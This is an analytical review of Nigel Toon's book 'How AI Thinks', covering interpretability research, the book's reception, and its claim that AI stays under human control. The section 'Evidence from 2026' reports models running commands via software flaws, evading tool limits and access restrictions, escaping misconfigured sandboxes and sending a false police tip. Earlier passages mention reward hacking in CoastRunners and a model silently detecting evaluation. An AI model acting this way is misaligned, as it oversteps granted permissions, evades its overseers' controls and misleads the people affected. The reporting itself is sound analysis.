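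Pictures still accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. Models had misread something visible in 53 per cent of them and failed to infer something the picture only implied in 41 per cent. Errors in abstract reasoning caused just 5 per cent. On written questions, people no longer have a clear lead. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 everyday puzzles and trick questions, gives a human score of 83.7 per cent, based on only nine people. On its website, the statement that this score beats every model is now crossed out.

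Toon's third complaint is that ChatGPT "never shares any doubts" about its answers. "Never" was too strong even in 2022. OpenAI's launch announcement that year included a ChatGPT reply stating that it could not tell what was wrong with some code without more context. But the problem he noticed is real. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that, before the final training that turned the model into an assistant, its probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. That training weakened the match. So a model can have usable information about its own reliability that users don't see.

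### Reading a trained network

The worked unit above shows almost all of how people train a network, but it doesn't show what a network with billions of parameters has learned. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find that out, and they disagree about how much they understand so far.

A well-known neuron, or unit, in an early image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. His explanation for the cat neuron is that it was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor*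 (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

The same summary quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata and Hilton may partly be talking about different things, since knowing what each neuron responds to is much easier than knowing how billions of parameters together produce an answer.

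*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron helped to produce the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Neurons added two unrelated ideas at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. Individual facts usually depended on many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

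The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less.

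A different approach is to translate a model's internal numbers into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe those numbers in words and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description, scoring the pair on how close the reconstruction was to the original. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

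## How reviewers and readers judged the book

Journalists liked *How AI Thinks* more than many of its readers did. They recommended it as a clear introduction, while readers who already knew something about AI often found it shallow. Some readers also doubted the book's main reassurance, that AI stays under human control because it is a tool made by people.

### The press

Simon Hunt reviewed the book in the Evening Standard on 2 February 2024, six days before it came out. He worried that people's enthusiasm for AI exceeded their understanding of it. Almost anyone can explain what ChatGPT is, he wrote, but few know what GPT stands for ("generative pre-trained transformer"). He called the book timely and accessible, and the publisher quotes him calling it "a fascinating read". Like Toon, Hunt wanted the public to understand AI. Toon hopes this understanding will make people less afraid, while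 Hunt expects AI to bring online threats that only people who understand it can tackle.

Toon's literary agents quote a Financial Times passage in which John Thornhill calls the book "sparky" and a "brisk and well-grounded introduction". "Well-grounded" is generous, given the book's mistakes about Gödel and Lemoine. Thornhill is more careful about the future, writing that the book covers how AI "may (we hope) be controlled".

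Nick Flaherty, who writes for electronics engineers at eeNews Europe, published his review on the day the book came out. It is the closest to a specialist's review. He found the book sensible and easy to read, and was impressed that Toon had got it through a major publisher so fast, but he thought it lacked depth in places. According to Flaherty, Toon mentions the bias that AI systems can pick up in training but leaves out key research on it. Flaherty also notes that Toon doesn't mention Timnit Gebru and the other researchers Google fired, or discuss where their work on AI ethics is heading.

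Gebru's work would have given Toon a strong example. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' programs for telling men from women in photographs. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over the "stochastic parrot" paper. (Google said that she had resigned.)

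Flaherty particularly liked Toon's treatment of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Writers on driverless cars often ask which victims a car should choose. Flaherty says Toon shows that this question rests on a false premise, but doesn't say what the premise is. The usual objection is that a real car would rarely have exactly two options and know the outcome of each for certain, so engineers do better to make it brake early.

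Fergus Byrne interviewed Toon for the September 2024 issue of Marshwood Vale Magazine, a local magazine in south-west England. He had expected the head of an AI company to promote AI, and was struck that Toon also raised hard questions about privacy and free speech. For example, somebody would have to read private messages to stop false information spreading through messaging apps. Toon asked whether Elon Musk or an elected government should decide what counts as bad. Byrne did not test the book's technical explanations. He thought Toon partly calmed fears of AI by explaining its history and how complex the human brain is. That is only limited reassurance, because a program can do harm without resembling a brain.

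No academic journal seems to have reviewed the book, so the most detailed criticism of its science, including the corrections on Gödel and parameters, comes from readers.

The endorsements are weaker evidence than the reviews, since publishers collect them to sell books. Microsoft had bought Toon's chips, and some of the endorsers had other ties to him. Andrew Mackenzie, the chairman of Shell, also chaired UK Research and Innovation while Toon sat on its board. Evelyn Welch runs the University of Bristol, in Graphcore's home city. None of the six people quoted is known for research in machine learning, so their praise is better evidence of the book's clarity than of its accuracy.

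### Readers on Goodreads

By June 2026, 314 people had rated the book on Goodreads, giving it an average of about 3.6 out of five stars. Fifty-four gave it five stars, 122 gave four, 108 gave three, 25 gave two and 5 gave one.

The page also had thirty written reviews, and the opinions in them depended largely on how much the reader already knew. Newcomers tended to find the book clear. One had used AI tools before and enjoyed learning how people developed them. Another compared the history to the television series *Connections*, in which seemingly unrelated inventions lead to one another.

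Readers with some background were often disappointed. One gave up halfway and called the book "very basic". Another wrote, "After reading this book I still don't know how AI thinks", and at least four more made a similar complaint about the title. One of them instead recommended the YouTube videos of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. Several of the disappointed readers still thought the book would suit beginners.

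The reader who corrected Toon on Gödel disagreed even with that, and expected the jumps between concepts and analogies to confuse beginners too. The newcomers' reviews suggest otherwise, but a newcomer can find an explanation clear without noticing that it is wrong. Someone who had never heard of parameters, for example, would have no reason to question Toon's definition of them.

The 314 people who rated the book cared enough to do so, so they may not be typical of its readers. If they were a random sample, the average rating among all readers would probably be between 3.5 and 3.7. The written reviews come from an even smaller group. One is an advertisement for an essay-writing service, and another ends with a note that AI wrote it. No one tested what readers had learned, which would be the best measure of a book like this.

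### From "a tool" to "under control"

Toon calls AI "just a tool that is following a method imprinted by humans". He seems to reason that because people write the method by which a computer learns, and the computer follows it, the result is a tool that people control like any other.

He is right that people write the method, but it only determines how the computer adjusts the parameters. Nobody chooses their final values, which determine what the system does. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. The computer followed the training method exactly, but the program didn't do what its makers wanted. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about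 20 per cent more than human players.

People can control some things without being able to predict them. AlphaGo's engineers couldn't predict its moves, or they could have beaten Lee Sedol themselves, but they knew what they had trained it to do and could switch it off. Toon compares AI to the domestication of wolves, according to a Goodreads reader who found the analogy misplaced. The analogy partly works, since people breed and train dogs without knowing how a dog's brain works. But unlike dogs, AI might become cleverer than its owners.

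The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for a singularity in 1965. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and so on. Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Several Goodreads readers say Toon doubts that a singularity will happen. One reports that he finds it unlikely "for various reasons" but doesn't list them. A Romanian reader says Toon argues that AI isn't conscious and is like a black box whose inputs and outputs people can control perfectly. The book reassured another reader that AI will always serve human purposes. A fourth welcomed Toon's optimism but wasn't sure he had justified it.

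As these readers summarise them, Toon's reasons are not strong enough. Good's machine would need to be skilled at designing other machines, but it would not need to be conscious. People who control a program's outputs can ignore a bad answer, but this is harder when the program can run commands and use websites by itself. Even if Toon is right about the singularity, an AI no cleverer than people could still do things nobody intended.

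The reader who disliked the wolves also accused Toon of "a troubling naivety" about risk. The reader thought Toon assumes without argument that people are special in having free will, motives and the ability to regulate themselves. If that assumption is wrong, human control would be less reassuring than he suggests, because people often act against their own interests.

Learning more about AI doesn't always make people less afraid of it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers Toon met, understands neural networks as well as almost anyone. According to the London Review of Books, he was surprised to conclude that existing algorithms already learned better than human brains. He left Google in 2023 and warned that machines cleverer than people were unlikely to leave people in charge. Yann LeCun, whom Toon also met, has dismissed such fears. Since experts disagree, a lack of understanding can't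 be the only reason people are afraid.

### Evidence from 2026

AI companies have since published evidence on how well they control their own systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, which Fortune reported in October 2026, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police complained that detecting and reporting this had taken two months.

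These incidents didn't require a conscious machine or a singularity. Anthropic judged their real-world impact minimal, notified the agencies involved, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Some of the fault lies with people, as Toon would expect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through recent internal tests for cases where a model had escaped its sandbox, a closed-off environment for testing. The company found no escapes from its own sandbox tooling, but it found that staff had set up some sandboxes wrongly and models had used the gaps. It has since added a program that blocks attempted escapes as they happen and alerts a person.

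OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives a sense of how much work control takes. The company now trains its most advanced models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has got online. Staff can also stop a research job, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

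OpenAI needs these measures because making a system is not enough to control it. Toon writes in one place that AI is under human control, and in another that people can keep it there. The incidents show that control is incomplete today, but the measures support the more modest claim that people may be able to achieve it with enough effort. The investor Avid Larizadeh-Duggan, who endorsed the book, attached a similar condition, writing that AI is under control "if we make time to learn how it works and thinks". Researchers are still far from meeting that condition.

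### Misuse and regulation

Toon thinks the danger comes from people misusing AI, according to a Goodreads reader, and he wants governments to act. He told Marshwood Vale Magazine that the law should ban deepfakes, which alter a person's image or a video of them speaking to change the message. He also wanted social media companies, search engines and shopping sites to warn users more clearly about what these businesses may do with their data.

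In UKTN's *Getting AI safety right* (2023), a podcast interview recorded before he attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, Toon warned against letting big technology companies shape the rules. This is a reasonable concern, though he had a commercial reason to raise it, because Graphcore competed with much larger companies. He also said that the government wasn't equipped to rein in the risks of AI. That is hard to reconcile with his assurance that people can keep AI "firmly" under control, since he relies on governments to do much of the controlling.

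Other writers still defend the idea that AI is a tool. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, summarises Doctorow's argument that talk of an uncontrollable monster hides the responsibility of the people who create and deploy AI for the harm. This is a good argument about responsibility, but people can be responsible for things they failed to control, as a chemical company is for an accidental leak.

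Some readers accepted much of what Toon said and were still afraid. One agreed that people will remain in control but, having little trust in them to make the right decisions, was "not sure whether this is reassuring or terrifying". Another recommended the book to everyone in a review titled "We should be terrified of what the future holds".
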